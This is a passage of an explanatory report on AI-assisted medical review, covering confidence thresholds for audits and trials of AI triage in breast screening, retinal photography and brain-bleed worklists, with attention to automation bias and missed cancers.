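| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 74.5% | 0.56 | 100% |

Every agent's confidence carried some information about whether it was right, but accuracy did not predict how much. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence ranked its errors less well. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its errors best but still needed a lot of review, partly because its scores came in coarse steps, so the nearest usable threshold sent more cases to review than necessary.

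For Opus 5, removing each error takes more reviews when the model is more confident. In 1,000 audits it would make about 243 errors, with about 158 in the less confident half and 85 in the more confident half. Chatrath and colleagues assume, but did not measure, that clinicians are right 90% of the time. On that assumption, reviewing the less confident 500 removes 108 errors and leaves 50, or about one error removed for every five reviews. Reviewing the other 500 removes only 35, or one for every 14 reviews. If clinicians were less than 83% accurate on those more confident cases, reviewing them would add errors.

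Once the target reached 85%, every agent had to refer more than 90% of audits for review. This is partly because Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds with a five-point safety margin, and clinicians who are right 90% of the time can't deliver more than 90% accuracy. But at the lower target, with Sonnet 5 and 30% of audits under review, about 11 in every 100 audits would still go out with an error that no clinician had seen.

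No threshold short of full review met the target for Gemini-3.1-Pro, which used only five different confidence values in all 750 audits. When a model gives right and wrong answers the same score, a stricter threshold can't separate them. If that score is 100%, the errors reach reviewers only if the organisation refers every case.

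## Breast screening in Germany: scans sorted into normal, suspicious and unsure

Chatrath and colleagues had to assume how accurate the reviewing clinicians would be, but researchers in Germany's breast screening programme for women aged 50 to 69 could record what radiologists did with a model's flags in their daily work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the PRAIM study, in which 119 radiologists read scans from 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The study was observational, with radiologists deciding for each scan whether to use the AI software.

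Two radiologists still read every scan in PRAIM, including those the model rated normal. The study therefore shows directly how flags change reviewers' work, but it gives only indirect evidence of what would happen if nobody read the unflagged scans.

### Double reading and the consensus conference

A screening examination in Germany consists of four X-rays, two of each breast. Two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound or MRI, and some women then have a biopsy.

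Of every 1,000 women in PRAIM, about 118 had their scans discussed at a conference, 42 came back for tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer. So radiologists spend most of their time on scans with nothing to find, and Germany, like many countries, is short of radiologists.

### Two thresholds

Vara, a Berlin company, makes the software that PRAIM tested. The software uses one model tuned to miss as few cancers as possible and another tuned to raise few false alarms. Both score each examination from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). If the first model's score falls below a low threshold, the examination gets a "normal" tag in the radiologist's worklist. If the second model's score exceeds a high threshold, the software prepares an alert, which Vara calls the safety net. Vara set the thresholds using older German scans so that about 60% of examinations would get the tag and 1.5%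 an alert. The rest are classed as unsure, and the software offers no advice on them.

In PRAIM, 56.7% of examinations were tagged normal, 1.5% crossed the alert threshold, and about 42% fell between the two. Radiologists could still infer a higher chance of cancer from a missing normal tag, since they found cancer in about 14 of every 1,000 examinations without the tag and fewer than 0.2 of every 1,000 with it.

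The design goes back to *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, in which Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) used past scans to simulate a model that settled the clear cases alone and referred the others to a radiologist. One test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 healthy scans from two sites that had supplied no training data. They set the lower threshold so that a target share of cancers would score above it, and the upper one so that a target share of healthy scans would score below it. The table shows three of the settings they tried.

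| Who decides | Cancers caught | Healthy scans cleared | Scans correctly tagged normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Both, thresholds at 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, thresholds at 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, thresholds at 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The model alone did worse than a radiologist on both measures. With the middle setting, the model and radiologist together did better than the radiologist alone on both, because the model decided only the scans on which it did better than radiologists. The first setting took the most work off radiologists but caught slightly fewer cancers than they did alone, and the last caught the most cancers but raised more false alarms.

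Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every tag and every alert, including the wrong ones, so the simulation did not test how radiologists react to them. The data also included only cancers that screening had found, so the test didn't count interval cancers, which both radiologists miss and which come to light before the woman's next screening.

### An alert that appears after the radiologist's decision

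In PRAIM, a radiologist first read each scan without any marks on the images. If she judged it suspicious, no alert appeared. If she judged it normal but the score was above the upper threshold, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious region and asked her to reconsider. She could then change her assessment or reject the alert.

This order limits automation bias because radiologists make their first judgement before seeing the model's prediction. Leibig and colleagues withheld the predictions for the same reason. The order also saves time, because radiologists deal with an alert only when they disagree with the prediction.

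The normal tag is visible in the worklist before the radiologist opens the scan. Eisemann and colleagues write that it "may exploit automation bias", because radiologists may be less likely to recall a healthy woman whose scan has the tag. But the tag could also lead them to dismiss a cancer that the model missed.

### What the alerts found

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. The AI group's rate was 17.6% higher (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

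The alerts can explain most of the additional cancers. In the AI group, 3,959 scans crossed the upper threshold. Radiologists first judged 2,233 of these scans normal and then saw the alert. They accepted 1,077 alerts and rejected 1,156. Of the women whose alerts they accepted, 541 came back for tests and 204 had cancer. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts shown. It is also 0.8 cancers for every 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted difference of one per 1,000 between the groups.

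Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That number is best read as an upper limit, because an alert responds to one radiologist's judgement and the other radiologist might have sent some of these women to the conference anyway.

It is harder to say how much the women gained. Of the one additional cancer per 1,000, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are still confined to a milk duct and in some women would never become dangerous. The software may therefore have led to some unnecessary treatment. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. If earlier detection helps, fewer interval cancers should appear in the following years.

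The same follow-up would show whether radiologists were right to reject 1,156 alerts. Among the accepted alerts, 19% led to a cancer diagnosis. If cancer was a tenth as common among the rejected alerts, radiologists dismissed about 22 cancers that the software had flagged. Eisemann and colleagues said they would examine these cases after two to three years. Women in the programme attend every two years, so the last participants were due again in early 2025. The University of Lübeck, which ran the study with Vara, lists the project as completed in April 2025, with the original paper as its only publication. The outcome of the rejected alerts therefore remains unpublished.

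### Radiologists who chose their software by the tag

A scan belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted a report through Vara's viewer, its program for viewing the images. The researchers had planned a fairly simple comparison of the two groups. During the study, they learned from radiologists and from Vara that some readers looked at the worklist tags first. These readers went through the normal-tagged scans in Vara's viewer, which had a separate tab for them, and then switched to their usual software for the rest.

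They had practical reasons. Everyone's annotations were easier to display at a consensus conference if all the readers had used the same software. For part of the study, Vara's viewer also couldn't enlarge all four images at once, which helps with suspicious scans. But the habit meant the model's tag influenced which group a scan joined. The normal tag was on 59.4% of scans in the AI group and 53.3% in the control group, so a larger share of the control group's scans were likely to show cancer.

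As a result, the unadjusted figures of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group hide much of the difference in detection. Among scans without the normal tag, radiologists found 15.7 per 1,000 in the AI group and 12.5 in the control group. If both groups had the same mix of tagged and untagged scans, these rates would give overall figures of about 6.9 and 5.6, close to the published adjusted figures.

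Eisemann and colleagues dropped their original plan and tested several statistical methods on simulated data. Only one removed the bias and still had a good chance of detecting a real effect. It estimates the probability that each scan would end up in the AI group, given the scan's tag and the radiologists who read it. It then weights the scan by the probability that it would have ended up in the group it wasn't in. If two radiologists used Vara's viewer for 95% of their normal-tagged scans, each normal-tagged scan they read with the viewer gets a weight of 0.05. The kinds of scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group count the most.

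The result for recalls depends more on this method than the result for cancers does. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher in the AI group, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Balancing the tags alone widens the gap to about 47 against 36. The gap disappears only after adjustment for who read the scans, presumably because radiologists who recall more women also used Vara's viewer more often. This adjustment is reasonable, since recall habits differ between radiologists, but the claim that the software didn't increase recalls depends on it.

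The detection result held up when the researchers also adjusted for age, breast density and earlier screening. They also applied the method to a placebo, which should have shown no effect. The estimated difference was 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so this check could have missed a moderate bias.

Vara paid for the PRAIM study, as MedTech Dive notes, and helped to design it, interpret the data and write the paper. Three of the 14 authors worked for the company, and five others were radiologists who used its product as customers. University of Lübeck researchers did the statistical analysis, and Vara employees reviewed it. Anonymised data on all 461,818 women are public, so others can check the results.

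### Sixteen seconds for a normal scan

In the AI group, the median reading time was 16 seconds for normal-tagged scans, 30 seconds for scans with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds for scans above the alert threshold. Some of the difference would exist without tags, because clearly healthy scans are quicker to read. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so nobody knows how long radiologists would have spent on the same scans without the tag.

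If the tag made radiologists less careful, they should have found fewer of the cancers that the model had wrongly marked as normal. The table shows what happened to the normal-tagged scans in each group, with rates per 100,000 in brackets.

| Normal-tagged scans | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a conference | 8,032 (5,186) | 5,454 (5,089) |
| Woman recalled | 1,905 (1,230) | 1,162 (1,084) |
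| Woman had a biopsy | 82 (53) | 86 (80) |
| Cancer found | 20 (12.9) | 25 (23.3) |

The cancer detection rate was 45% lower in the AI group, where radiologists found 20 cancers. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36.

The numbers are too small for a firm conclusion. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.31 to 1.00, so the data fit anything from a two-thirds reduction to no difference. If four of the control group's 25 cancers had been in the AI group instead, the gap would shrink from 45% to 21%.

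Such a shift is possible because radiologists chose their software. A radiologist who noticed a suspicious spot on a normal-tagged scan in Vara's viewer might still switch programs for the better zoom and the easier conference. If she then submitted her report from the other software, and her colleague used it too, a cancer on that scan counted towards the control group. The adjustment for tags can't correct this, because it treats all normal-tagged scans alike.

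Other features of the study would make automation bias look smaller than it was. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer, so the other could catch a cancer without seeing the tag. Some readers in the control group had also seen the tags in the worklist before they switched viewers.

The conference figures are just as hard to interpret. Radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of normal-tagged scans to a conference, so those who saw the tag did not simply clear these scans. But the AI group's radiologists sent 23% of scans without the tag to a conference, against 18% in the other group, and accepted alerts account for at most one percentage point of that difference. The normal tag may have made the AI group's radiologists less suspicious than usual, or the radiologists and scans in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Experiments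 that control what each clinician sees can better separate these explanations. All the figures also leave out cancers that both readers missed, which are the cases where automation bias would cause harm.

### If nobody had read the normal scans

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the software had closed every normal-tagged case in the AI group without a radiologist reading it. Radiologists' workload would have fallen by 56.7%. They would still have found 16.7% more cancers than in the control group, almost the same gain as before, and would have recalled 15% fewer women.

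The gain barely changes because only 20 of the AI group's 1,679 cancers (1.2%) were in normal-tagged scans. Radiologists read about 7,700 of these scans for each cancer they found. At the average reading time of 39 seconds, that is about 84 hours of work for one reader, and two radiologists read every scan. A few long readings pull the average well above the median. Of the 1,905 women recalled from these scans, 1,885 did not have cancer.

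But radiologists found the 20 cancers while many of them could see the tag. If the tag made them less thorough, they found fewer cancers than they otherwise would have, which makes skipping their reading seem safer than it is. At the control group's rate, the loss would be about 2% of cancers instead of 1.2%. That is still much smaller than the gain from the alerts, so the calculation holds unless normal-tagged scans contain many cancers that neither group found.

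Vara's company article *PRAIM* calls the scenario "a practical path forward". In September 2026, Vara announced a CE mark, which allows medical devices to be sold in the European Union, for software that reports "clearly normal" breast scans without a radiologist reading them. Vara's press release, reproduced by its investor VI Partners as *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), describes the PRAIM study as "an important evidence base" for the certification. Constantin's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (2026) points out that PRAIM tested a different use, in which radiologists read every scan. Trials in Spain and Sweden provide more direct evidence on giving low-risk scans fewer readers.

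Vara attributes the certification to a monitoring system called ATMON. It tracks changes in X-ray equipment, cancer detection and recall rates at each site, and returns the site to full reading if they move outside set limits. Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to stop reading normal scans immediately, and national guidelines would have to allow it first.

Monitoring of this kind should catch a sudden failure, such as a new X-ray machine that distorts the scores. A small rise in missed cancers is much harder to see. The median PRAIM site screened about 40,000 women in 20 months and would find about 250 cancers, but chance alone would typically move that count by about 16 in either direction. Missing 1.2% of the cancers would lower the count by about three, and even missing four times as many would lower it by only about 12, which is within the normal variation.

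Auditing unflagged cases is also less useful here than in the earlier worked example, where a random check of 450 cases found about ten errors. At the rates in PRAIM, radiologists who read a random 10,000 scans tagged normal would find one or two cancers. A screening programme would learn more by tracking which women whose scans were tagged normal develop cancer before or at their next screening, but those results can take up to two years.

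## Breast screening in Spain and Sweden: scans that one reader or nobody sees

In the German study, two radiologists read every scan, whatever tag the software gave it. Two trials published in 2026 used a risk score to reduce the number of readers. In Sweden's MASAI trial, most scans in the AI group had one reader instead of two. Spain's AITIC trial tested a strategy in which nobody reads almost two-thirds of the scans.

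Both trials used version 1.7 of Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. It scores each examination from 1 to 10 and is meant to give each score to about a tenth of examinations. Cancers are concentrated at the high scores. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim safety analysis of MASAI by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports 244 cancers among the first 39,996 women in the AI group. Of these, 208 were in the 7% of examinations that scored 10, 30 were in the 16% that scored 8 or 9, and six were in the 76% that scored 7 or less.

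### One reader for most scans in Sweden

MASAI's computer system randomly assigned each woman's scan to AI-supported reading or to the usual two radiologists. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read. In the AI group, one radiologist read scans that the AI scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. On scans scored 8 or more, they first looked without marks, and could then see the AI's marks on suspicious regions.

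Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. A single reader may miss a cancer that a second would have caught. Many such cancers should later appear as interval cancers, so the trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results for 105,915 women, each followed for at least two years. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading did not raise the rate by more than 20%. It passed narrowly, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

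The Lancet's press release, which ecancer published as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), describes the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. The counts were 82 with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's paper, notes that the drop was not significant, yet concludes that the trial confirms a role for AI-supported reading. That conclusion is fair if the question is whether one reader with AI can replace two, but the trial has not shown that AI prevents interval cancers.

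Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, while sensitivity was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420 known cancers) and 73.8% without (262 of 355). Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the next two years. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by about as much. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, reports a range whose most favourable end, 0.70 fewer per 1,000 women, would still mean only about 37 fewer. Many of the additional cancers would probably have surfaced later, in which case finding them early may still help, or never, in which case treatment does only harm. The next screening round should help to distinguish these two groups.

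The trial's designers, Lång and colleagues, hoped that a low score would make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women and that a high score would make them less likely to dismiss a cancer. They saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because the false positive rate was the same in both groups. But the harm on a low-scoring scan would be a missed cancer, which the false positive rate doesn't measure. The interval cancer result limits how large this effect can be overall, but doesn't show what happened at each score. In earlier studies of the same software version, about 45% of interval cancers had scored 10, so slightly more than half would have had scores for which MASAI used only one reader.

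In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, Lång told Allegretto that the team is now running the software on the control group's scans to compare radiologists with and without AI on scans with the same score. The team is also checking which interval cancers were visible on the original scans.

### No reader for most scans in Spain

Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran the AITIC trial in Córdoba's screening programme. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a paired design, in which all 31,301 women's scans went through two strategies in parallel. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the AI strategy, the software cleared scans it scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Because every scan also got the standard reading, a woman whose cancer had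 a low score could still be recalled.

| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with no human reading | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 15.2% more cancers. It also recalled 14.8% more women (95% interval 9.0% to 20.6%), according to the trial's abstract, reproduced by the Institut National du Cancer in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). The trial's limit was a 5% increase, so the strategy failed the test on recalls. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy. The AI strategy recalled roughly 220 more women and found 30 more cancers.

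Nearly all of the gain came from the 17,333 women who had ordinary digital mammography. Among them, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000, or about 28 in total. The other 13,968 women had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into thin slices of the breast. For them, cancer detection and recalls stayed about the same, and almost the only benefit was the time radiologists saved.

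### The cancers that only one strategy found

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. The AI strategy found 228 of them and missed 24 that standard reading found. Standard reading found 198 and missed 54 that the AI strategy found. OncoDaily reports that 11 of the 24 had a score of 7 or less, so no radiologist would have read those scans under the AI strategy.

| | Found by both | Only by standard reading | Only by the AI strategy |
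|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 1–7, unread in the AI strategy | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Scored 8–10, read in both strategies | 174 | 13 | 54 |
| All scans | 174 | 24 | 54 |

Radiologists did read the scans for the other 13 cancers, with AI support, but did not recall the women. Two pairs of radiologists will always disagree on some scans, so a few cancers would appear in each "only" column even if the AI had no effect. A split of 54 to 13 is too uneven for disagreement alone to explain.

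The table also separates the two effects that make up the net gain of 15.2%. On the scans that people read under both strategies, the AI strategy found 41 more cancers than standard reading, but it lost 11 by leaving the other scans unread. If radiologists had read the low-scoring scans as well, they might have found up to 239 cancers. The two effects may not be fully independent, since radiologists may be more alert when they have a third of the usual number of scans, and the trial can't show how much of the gain this explains.

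Nine of the 11 unread cancers were in tomosynthesis scans. The cuts in reading for each scan type imply that the software cleared about 9,150 tomosynthesis scans and 10,760 mammograms, or about one unread cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis scans and one per 5,400 cleared mammograms. The software may be worse at reading tomosynthesis. Or the mammogram count may be too low, because the trial counts an unread cancer only if the standard readers found it, and ordinary mammograms hide some cancers that radiologists can see in tomosynthesis. Eleven cases are too few to rule out either explanation.

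### Cancers that both strategies missed

The 252 known cancers exclude any that both strategies missed. The AI strategy found 90% of the known cancers and standard reading found 79%, but both percentages overestimate sensitivity. If another 50 of the women had cancers that both strategies missed, the figures would drop to 75% and 66%. The AI strategy would still have found 15% more cancers than standard reading, so the paired design gives a fair comparison even though it can't measure how many cancers screening misses.

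Following the women for two years would not fully solve the problem. When either strategy finds a cancer, doctors treat it, so nobody learns whether it would have caused symptoms before the next screening. Any interval cancer that appears was missed by both strategies, so it can't show which is better. MASAI could compare interval cancers because each woman's scan went through only one kind of reading.

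The 54 cancers gained and the 24 lost may not be equally dangerous, but comparing the totals treats them alike. The AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more in situ cancers, which may never become dangerous. The result still favours AI because it found more invasive cancers, but the overall 15.2% increase in detection may overstate the benefit to women's health.

### Choosing the score below which nobody looks

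AITIC's threshold was closely tied to a workload target. The hypothesis in its registration, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva's page *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, was that reading only scans scoring above 7 would cut the work by more than half. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, propose choosing a threshold by how many additional cancers it would cause a programme to miss.

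The first step is to run the model on old scans with known outcomes and count the cancers below a possible threshold. The next is to subtract those that radiologists had also missed, since leaving these scans unread loses nothing. The last is to subtract any additional cancers that radiologists would find among the scans they still read, because they have fewer scans to read and a higher share of them show cancer. In symbols,

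additional missed cancers = E − p × H,

where E is the number of cancers below the threshold that radiologists had caught, H is the number above it that they had missed, and p is the share of H that they would now find.

Bernstein and colleagues applied this to 114,229 mammograms from one centre in San Francisco, using an open-source model called Mirai. Of the women screened, 864 were diagnosed with cancer within a year. The table compares two thresholds, assuming p is 30%.

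| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans left unread | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, caught by radiologists (E) | 30 | 141 |
| Cancers missed among the other scans (H) | 129 | 66 |
| Additional missed cancers | about −9 | 121 |

The threshold of 0.20 comes from Youden's J, a standard method that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, and so values a percentage point of each equally. With 864 cancers and 113,365 healthy scans, this means treating one missed cancer as no worse than about 131 unnecessary readings. Few screening programmes would knowingly accept that ratio. Even if radiologists found all 66 cancers they had previously missed, that would not make up for the 141 lost at this threshold.

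At 0.05 the method predicts no increase in missed cancers, which is why Bernstein and colleagues use it as their safer example. But that prediction assumes a p of 30%, an illustrative figure that nobody has measured. The number of missed cancers would stay the same if p were 23% (30 ÷ 129). If radiologists found only 10% of the cancers they used to miss, the programme would miss about 17 more than before. If they found 70%, it could leave about 53% of scans unread without missing more cancers than before.

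In AITIC, the measured value of E was 11 and the net gain on the remaining scans was 41, so 30 fewer cancers were missed. But AITIC's radiologists also used the software to help read the remaining scans, which Bernstein and colleagues' scenario does not require. A programme that only removed low-scoring scans from the queue could not be expected to achieve the same gain.

A hospital also can't copy a threshold from one model to another. With Mirai set to leave 63% of scans unread, about the same share as in AITIC, 1.4 of every 1,000 unread scans contained a cancer that radiologists had caught, compared with 0.55 in AITIC. The women and the follow-up differed, so these rates don't show which model is better, but a hospital would need to run the calculation on its own scans.

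A new version of the same software needs to be checked again. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that Transpara 2.1 gave 93.5% of the cancers found by screening a score of 10, compared with 87.1% for the version used in both trials. About 45% of interval cancers got that score with either version. The newer version should therefore put fewer cancers that a radiologist would have caught into the single-reader or unread group, but the comparison gives no evidence that it is better at finding cancers that radiologists miss.

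### Eye photographs, where unread images lowered sensitivity

*Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) simulated a system in which software only removed images from the queue, so specialists saw just the ones it marked positive. The simulation used 6,904 photographs of the retina that three specialists had already graded independently. VUNO, the software's maker, took part in the study.

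| Disease | Images still read | Sensitivity, specialists alone | Sensitivity with triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 7–8% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 12% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 14–17% | 85.7% | 84.5% |

The simulation kept the specialists' original answers, so triage could lower sensitivity by turning correct positives into misses, but could not raise it. The useful finding is therefore the size of the drop. For diabetic retinopathy, each specialist had correctly identified 417 diseased images, and triage turned 15 of those, or 3.6%, into misses. The developers had set the threshold on other data to catch 99% of cases, so the expected loss was about 1%. A stricter threshold, meant to catch 99.5%, reduced the drop in sensitivity from about three percentage points to one and added very little reading. For macular degeneration,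 the stricter threshold added more reading and recovered almost no sensitivity.

Leaving scans unread had a similar effect in the Spanish study and this one, although their overall results look opposite. The 11 cancers in AITIC's unread scans were 5.6% of the 198 that standard reading found, a larger loss than triage caused for any of the three eye diseases. AITIC still found more cancers overall because AI support on the remaining scans more than offset that loss.

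Park and colleagues looked at 12 of the images that the software wrongly cleared. Some had obvious abnormalities, including advanced diabetic disease with scar tissue and, in one eye, scars from earlier laser treatment. These resemble the novel cases that a model can get wrong with high confidence. Several others showed damage from severe short-sightedness, which specialists had labelled as macular degeneration because the form had no box for other abnormalities. The software was arguably right that the target disease was absent, but these patients may still have needed a doctor. If nobody reads a scan, nobody can notice a disease other than the one being screened for.

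### Whether the trade is worth it

The case for leaving low-scoring scans unread is that standard reading misses cancers too. Of the 252 known cancers in AITIC, two radiologists without AI missed 54 and the AI strategy missed 24. Before her scan is scored, a woman with cancer is more likely to have it found under the AI strategy, which needs barely a third of the readings. The cancers it misses may also be less urgent than average. In a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, Iris Chen and colleagues found that the cancers AI missed were commonly smaller and had no microscopic spread to the lymph nodes, as Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports.

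However, people could have caught many of these cancers. Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers* (2025) reports that 95 of 154 cancers missed by AI in one study were "actionable", often hidden by dense tissue or in unusual places. Missed cancers were also more common in younger women. If the software consistently gives a certain kind of tumour a low score, it may clear that tumour again at the next screening, while a new pair of radiologists might notice it. Outcomes could then improve on average but get worse for women with that kind of tumour.

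It is also unclear who is responsible for a scan that nobody read. Lång and colleagues cite unsettled ethical and legal questions as a reason to leave the final decision with radiologists. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the Spanish researchers also called for studies of the legal and safety issues.

The comparison with standard reading also leaves out a system that keeps AI support but has one person read the low-scoring scans. In AITIC, that would have added 19,917 readings and found at most 11 more cancers, or about 1,800 readings for each. The total number of readings would still have been 32% below standard reading. Restricting the extra reader to tomosynthesis would have taken about 1,000 readings per additional cancer, but that rule is based on nine cases and needs testing on new scans before use.

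MASAI's single readers found one cancer for about every 5,000 scans scored 1 to 7, which takes a radiologist 100 hours at the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. A programme with enough radiologists may well decide to use their time this way. A programme that is months behind could find more cancers by using those hours to screen women still waiting, since even standard double reading in MASAI's control group found a cancer for about every 400 readings.

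## Brain scans and chest X-rays: AI that changes the reading order

The AI strategy in the Spanish trial left most scans without a human reading. Many hospitals are more cautious and have people read every scan, but move the ones a model flags to the front of the list. Radiologists call this worklist triage. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, report that their employer, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has cleared more than 87 triage products. Twelve of those they examined look for bleeding inside the skull, which can cause brain damage or death if doctors find it late.

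### A missed bleed waits longer

Suppose ten head scans are waiting and each takes 10 minutes to read. The fourth and the eighth show a bleed. The software flags the eighth, misses the fourth and raises a false alarm on the sixth.

| Scan | Wait in order of arrival | Wait with flagged scans first |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no bleed | 0 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 4, missed bleed | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |
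| 6, false alarm | 50 minutes | 0 minutes |
| 8, flagged bleed | 70 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 10, no bleed | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |

A radiologist opens the flagged bleed an hour sooner and the missed one 20 minutes later. The ten waits total 450 minutes in either order, because reordering the scans doesn't speed up reading. On a real list, new scans keep arriving, and each newly flagged one would push the missed bleed back further.

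Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, calculate the average effect. For patients who have the disease,

average wait = sensitivity × wait of flagged scans + (1 − sensitivity) × wait of unflagged scans.

In one of their examples, a single radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan and is busy 80% of the time. One scan in ten shows the disease, and the software flags 95% of diseased scans and clears 88% of healthy ones. It shortens the average wait for patients with the disease by about 36 minutes. By standard queueing formulas, the average wait is 40 minutes without the software. With it, flagged scans wait about 2 minutes on average and unflagged scans about 50. Patients with the disease therefore wait about 38 minutes less if the software flags their scans, but the 5% it misses wait about 10 minutes longer.

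A scan can also move down the reading list because it shows an emergency that the software isn't designed to detect. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a list with three such emergencies: a blocked brain artery, a subdural bleed (under the brain's outer lining) and a subarachnoid bleed (around the brain's surface). The simulated hospital had software for the first two. Patients with subarachnoid bleeds waited much longer than they would have without software, although their condition was more urgent in the simulation than a subdural bleed. Making the subdural software less precise helped them, because its false alarms moved some of their scans up the list.

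That simulation had one radiologist, and no hospital data have confirmed its results. Real bleed detectors cover more than one type of bleed but can be much weaker on some types than others. AuntMinnie's *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow* describes one that caught 80% of subarachnoid bleeds and 69% of subdural ones.

### Tests on brain bleeds

In an early test published in 2020, Thomas O'Neill and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas delivered the same software's flags in three ways, as Stempniak reports in *Artificial intelligence prioritizes radiologists' CT work list, reducing turnaround and wait times*. Neither a pop-up on a side monitor nor a mark next to the scan in the worklist affected how long scans waited. Waits changed only when the hospital used the mark to move scans up the list. Flagged scans then waited about 12 minutes and unflagged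 ones between 15 and 16, adjusted for queue length. Some of that gap may be delay added to the unflagged scans, which the comparison would count as a benefit to the flagged ones.

The study covered only one kind of scan and, according to Health Imaging's *AI tells radiologists which CTs to read next*, left out scans completed outside normal hours. Bhalla and O'Connor (2021), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*, ask how a mixed list should rank a head scan with a bleed against a chest X-ray with both a collapsed lung and pneumonia. They suggest that the ranking should also consider how long each scan has waited, which would limit the delay to a case the AI missed.

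A larger study, *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024), found no gain. It compared 3,716 head scans that radiologists read without the software in early summer 2021 with 6,238 that they read with it that autumn. Scans with a bleed took an average of 147.1 minutes to report without the software and 149.9 minutes with it. Accuracy did not improve either, and had little room to, because radiologists working alone already found 98.6% of bleeds. With the software, their false alarms rose slightly, from about 2 to 7 per 1,000 scans without a bleed.

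*Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists' workflow* (2025), in the journal Diagnostic and Interventional Radiology, reports a better result from a hospital in Seoul. The software put a probability of bleeding next to each scan in the worklist, and two radiologists used it to choose what to read next. On a typical day with about 12 scans, the median position of a bleed in the reading order moved from about seventh to first or second. The radiologists also recognised both bleeds the software missed.

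The hospital's reporting times are weaker evidence. The average time to report a scan with a bleed fell by 40%, from about 24 hours to 14.5. But the time for scans without a bleed fell by 43%, which reordering alone can't explain. The first period had 541 scans and the second had 415, so the radiologists may have had less to do.

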